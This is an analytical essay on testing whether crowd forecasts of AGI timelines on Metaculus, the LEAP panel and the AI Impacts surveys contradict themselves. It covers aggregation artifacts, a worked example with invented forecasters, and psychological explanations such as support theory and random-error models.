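Someone who has each person's answers can remove the possible causes one at a time:

1. Check that the definitions really are linked. This includes conditions, deadlines and what the number measures. LEAP's 23% for rapid AI progress, the subject of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), fails here, because it was a forecast share of votes and not a probability. If the definitions aren't linked, there is no contradiction to explain.
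2. Recompute every crowd forecast with equal weights.
3. Keep only the overlap group.
4. For each person, use answers given close together in time, say within a month. If someone later revised only one of them, go back to the last set they gave together, or leave them out.
5. Replace the medians with a linear pool on every question.

If the total still isn't 100% after step 5, or the order is still wrong, at least one person's own answers must have the same error, because a linear pool preserves the total and the order when everyone's answers get them right.

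An average can be consistent even when individual forecasters are not, because opposite errors can cancel. So whether or not the crowd's figures look consistent, it helps to count how many forecasters contradict themselves, by how much and in which direction. Totals of 99% or 101% are probably due to rounding.

Products and gaps need a check on each person from the start, since a linear pool doesn't preserve products or the gaps between median dates. For a product, one compares the person's answer on both events with the product of their other two answers. A gap is harder. If someone's curves have means, the mean gap must equal the difference between the mean dates. If they don't, there is a weaker test that needs only the cumulative curves. For any date t and any length of time x:

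P(gap is at most x) ≤ P(general AI by t + x) + P(weakly general AI after t)

This holds because, if the gap is no longer than x, either weakly general AI hasn't arrived by t, or it has and general AI follows by t + x. Suppose Ada gives weakly general AI a 90% chance by the start of 2029 and general AI a 15% chance by the start of 2031. She can then give at most a 10% + 15% = 25% chance to a gap of two years or less. If her median for the gap is two years, she has contradicted herself, because that median requires a chance of at least 50%.

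The last step is to estimate how much of the remaining violation could be due to chance. A bootstrap does this by randomly drawing a new crowd of the same size from the overlap group, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the violation. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results give a range. Each draw has to keep each person's answers together, because drawing them separately for each question would bring back the different pools that step 3 removed.

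### A worked example

A site asks in three separate questions whether a company, a government or someone else will build the first AGI. It publishes weighted medians, giving answers from the past month three times the weight of older ones. Here are the standing forecasts of 130 invented people.

| Group | People | A company | A government | Someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company camp | 30 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
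| Government camp | 30 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Partial updaters | 10 | 75% | 30% | 10% | 115% |
| Overcounters | 20 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 120% |
| Visitors | 40 | 90% | – | – | – |

All of the visitors answered the company question in the past month, and nobody else did. The government camp reaffirmed its 40% on the government question during that month. The partial updaters originally gave 60%, 30% and 10%, then raised the first figure last year without changing the others. The overcounters gave all three of their answers on the same day.

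The definitions pass: exactly one of the three outcomes must happen. The other steps give these crowd forecasts.

| | A company | A government | Someone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 90% | 40% | 10% | 140% |
| Equal weights | 80% | 30% | 10% | 120% |
| Overlap group only | 70% | 30% | 10% | 110% |
| Answers from the same time | 70% | 30% | 10% | 110% |
| Linear pool | 65.6% | 26.7% | 12.2% | 104.4% |

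Of the 40 excess points, 4.4 remain because the 20 overcounters in the overlap group of 90 are each 20 points too high. Skipping step 4 would have raised the count from 20 people to 30 by including ten who didn't believe the contradiction. A bootstrap puts the remaining excess between about 3 and 6 points, so it isn't due to chance.

The number of points the table attributes to each cause (20 to recency weighting, 10 to different pools, and so on) depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst had removed the visitors first, that step would have taken away 20 points instead of 10. The visitors matter both because they skipped two questions and because they have triple weight, and whichever step comes first includes the overlap between the two effects.

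| Cause | Points, in the order above | Points, in reverse order | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency weighting | 20 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| Different pools | 10 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Outdated answers | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Median rule | 5.6 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Individual inconsistency | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The columns add up to 40 except for rounding. The last column is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. It treats the causes evenly, but it is a convention rather than a measurement. Only the bottom row is the same in every order, because every order ends with the same people, answers and rule. That row is the one we need to tell whether anyone contradicted themselves.

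The test reduces the sample from the 130 people behind the published 140% to the 90 behind the final 104.4%. It also doesn't show whether the visitors would have been coherent if they had answered all three questions.

### When only crowd forecasts are public

Most readers can't see individual answers, but they can still do step 1, look up the combining rule, and use the forecaster counts to work out the maximum size of the overlap group. Sometimes this is enough. If a survey asked everyone both questions at one sitting, nobody skipped either, and both results are equally weighted medians or both are equally weighted averages, then a reversed order in the published results proves that some respondents gave answers in that order. Metaculus' published forecasts can't prove this, because both the weights and the pools differ between questions.

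Metaculus used to make part of the test easier. MetaculR (2022), a software package for working with the site's data, returned the crowd's median and mean on a yes-or-no question, each with and without recency weighting. Those four figures are enough for step 2 and for changing the rule. Around October 2024, the site reorganized the data it supplies to outside programs. According to christian's *Updates to Metaculus API*, the Community Prediction is now labeled "recency_weighted" and sits in a list of aggregates, and the old field for an unweighted version is gone. It is unclear from the notice whether the new list has a replacement.

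Steps 3 and 4 need individual answers and an identifier that links each person's answers across questions. The Kairosis study, for example, used individual Metaculus answers to 650 questions, but it combined the answers to each question separately, so it didn't need to match people across questions.

For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the questions, group forecasts and analyses of the panelists' reasons. Its summary of the eighth wave doesn't mention a release of individual answers, although the institute evidently has a record of which answers came from the same person.

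The institute also did part of step 3 for the 2022 tournament. When Hadshar compared the tournament with the later survey, the tournament medians covered only people who took both. One question, whether world output will ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, appeared in both. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The experts' median was 19% in the tournament, 16.9% in the tournament among the ten who also took the survey, and 10% in the survey. The survey figure comes from 58 experts, most of whom weren't among the ten. To remove the difference in pools, the institute would have had to restrict the survey median to those ten as well.

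AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, publishes the full set of anonymized responses, so anyone can rerun its calculations.

### The 2023 case

The 2023 mismatch involved the gap between two dates, and taking medians can by itself make the median gap differ from the difference between the median dates. A single set of scenarios could produce all three published medians, so they don't show whether any forecaster was inconsistent.

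The definitions could still be a cause, since *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* leaves unclear which version of weak AGI the gap question used. Different forecaster pools could also be a cause, because in later readings the gap question had far too few forecasters for the overlap limit to apply. Mixed rules and outdated answers fit the case poorly.

The test for gaps needs more than medians. At the two median dates, the right-hand side of the formula is 50% + 50%, so any probability satisfies it. Some other points on the curves are available for October 2025, when the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033, with a median gap of 32.8 months. If one person held all of these forecasts, and their probability rose in a straight line between those two dates, they would contradict themselves only if they also gave weakly general AI at least an 87%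 chance by April 2028, 90% by October 2028, or a still higher figure by some later date. The crowd's median date for weakly general AI was October 2027, and almost nobody with that median would give such high probabilities for dates six or twelve months later.

So in October 2025, when the mismatch was slightly larger than in 2023, one person could probably have given the crowd's numbers and passed this test. The subtraction fell well short of showing that the crowd was irrational. To find out whether real forecasters were inconsistent, someone would have to check the responses of those who answered all three questions.

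### Asking the same people again

An organizer can keep the pool fixed by comparing only the people who answered every wave of a survey, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its LEAP panel. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Panelists divided their probability among the levels, and the institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves.

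| | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Because the same people answered both times, newcomers and dropouts can't explain the rise. The share of these experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level also rose, from 38% to 53%. But this comparison leaves out at least a quarter of the panel's experts and superforecasters, whose views may have changed differently.

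Individual forecasts changed in more varied ways than the averages did. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some of those who lowered their forecasts presumably had reasons, but the question was the same and most AI news was about rapid progress, so part of this movement may just be people answering somewhat differently when asked again.

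This comparison covers one question at two times. The same restriction would also work for linked questions, and the institute already has what it needs to apply it.

### Assigning questions at random

An organizer can also split one group of people at random, so that the parts differ only by chance, and ask each part a different question. AI Impacts did this in an October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The organizers invited everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

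Some respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others were asked about full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

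Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to each person's three points and averaged the fitted cumulative curves. They used this method, a linear pool with equal weights, for both milestones.

| Survey | Every task: 10% year | Every task: 50% year | Every occupation: 10% year | Every occupation: 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
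| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (the question about tasks) and 774 about full automation of labor (the question about occupations). The 50% date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too, and full automation of labor should arrive no later.

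Almost none of the artifacts are present here. The pools were random subsets of one population, the answers came in within three weeks, recent answers got no extra weight, and the aggregation rule was a linear pool, which can't reverse the order of two milestones. Chance is also a poor explanation for a gap of more than sixty years that has appeared three times. The pool of researchers changed between 2022 and 2023, when the survey went from two venues to six, but this doesn't affect a comparison within one year.

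#### Are the two milestones equivalent?

Grace and colleagues find the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations surprising, and say they don't know what causes it. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed the answers. But they also point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. They add that respondents answered other questions before the one about all occupations. They forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go.

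The survey's wording rules out the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which resolves the contradiction by describing full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. That extra requirement would explain a later date. Some respondents may still have read the question that way, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has happened to the economy. If so, they answered a different question rather than contradicting themselves, and step 1 should have revealed this misreading.

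Random assignment can't show whether individual researchers contradict themselves. The two groups seem to have been made up of different people, so there may be nobody whose answers on both milestones can be compared. The survey shows only that one population gives incompatible answers to two questions that look equivalent. An organizer can check for individual contradictions by asking everyone both questions, but the first answer may then influence the second.

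#### Asking for years or for probabilities

The survey also randomly varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years, which was 10, 20 or 40 for high-level machine intelligence.

In the 2023 survey, the 875 people who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, while the 837 who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also got later dates when they asked for probabilities. If people had a settled view of how the probability rises over time, the kind of question wouldn't affect the date.

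The proof that median dates and median probabilities match is correct, but it assumes that a person would give the same curve whether asked for a date or a probability. If people's answers depend on which they are asked for, a platform could show a gap of many years between a date question and a yes-or-no question on the same milestone, even if it asked the same people, weighted them equally and used one aggregation rule for both.

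Curve fitting may contribute to these differences. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points, and the two halves of the sample supplied points in different places. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. The problem is worse for full automation of labor. Respondents who gave probabilities were asked about years no later than 2073, so a 50% date of 2116 depends on how the fitted curves continue after the last answer. AI Impacts published a reanalysis with open-source code in December 2024, so others can try different fitting and averaging methods.

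Some survey participants also contradicted themselves directly. The researchers threw out 555 answers from 206 participants, about 7% of those whose answers they checked, who gave a milestone a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Many may have misread the question, since some gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they had been asked to divide it among three periods. Their answers are genuinely inconsistent by the definition used so far, but they are weak evidence of what these people believed about AI.

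AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* on October 31, 2025 that the results were "coming soon". Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### Why individuals contradict themselves

One of psychologists' main explanations for incoherent probabilities is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Unpacking a description, which means spelling out the ways the event could happen, brings more of those ways to mind, so people give the description a higher probability.

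In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged the probability that a random death in the United States would have a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%. Support theory implies that people's probabilities for two complementary outcomes add up to 100%, but that the total tends to exceed 100% when there are three or more outcomes. If a site asks separately about every possible builder of AGI, we should therefore expect the probabilities to add up to more than 100%.

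Experience with forecasting doesn't necessarily prevent such errors. In 1982, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about events in the following year. On average, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. The other put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a break at 0.47%, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. As in the AI Impacts survey, the groups were made up of different people, so the contradiction was between random halves of a crowd.

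Unpacking may also help explain the late date for full automation of labor. A respondent who has thought about surgeons and then looked for the hardest occupation to automate has several vivid reasons why automation might not be complete by a given year. Someone asked about "every task" may not picture anything that specific. This explanation fits the order of the questions, but the survey didn't test it.

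Fintan Costello and Paul Watts gave a different account in a 2014 paper, *Surprisingly Rational*. They suggested that people reason according to probability theory but make random errors. In their model, someone estimates a probability by recalling examples and counting those in which the event happened, and misreads each example with a small probability d. If the true proportion is P, the average estimate is:

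(1 − 2d) × P + d

The errors push estimates toward 50%, because a rare event offers more chances to count a "no" as a "yes" than the other way round. For m outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the average total is:

1 + (m − 2) × d

This total is always 100% with two outcomes and above 100% with more, as support theory predicts. A d of 7.5% would produce the 15-point difference in the deaths experiment, and a d of only 4.4% would produce the 104.4% left at the end of the worked example. Averaging over a larger crowd doesn't remove the excess, because everyone's answers are pushed toward 50%.

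Costello and Watts tested their idea with combinations of probabilities in which the errors should cancel. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is zero. In the model, two of the four terms add d and two subtract it, so the same sum computed from people's answers should also average zero. They found averages close to zero, even though the same people's answers broke other rules of probability in the usual ways.

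Noise can also make many forecasters seem to put milestones in the wrong order. Suppose everyone really thinks weakly general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date and general AI has a 45% chance, but each answer carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 36% of them will then give general AI the higher figure. Counting these reversals would suggest widespread confusion, but the average answers would still be in the right order.

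Random errors are a weaker explanation for the 69-year reversal in the AI Impacts survey. In the model, noise leaves a true 50% at 50%, so it shouldn't change the date when a curve crosses 50%, apart from any distortion that curve fitting adds.

Organizers could measure the noise by asking some people the same question twice, a few weeks apart, and seeing how much their answers vary. If the violations between linked questions are no larger than that variation would produce, there is little reason to think the forecasters hold contradictory beliefs. If the violations are larger, and mostly go in one direction that the push toward 50% can't explain, the forecasters probably do hold contradictory beliefs about AGI.
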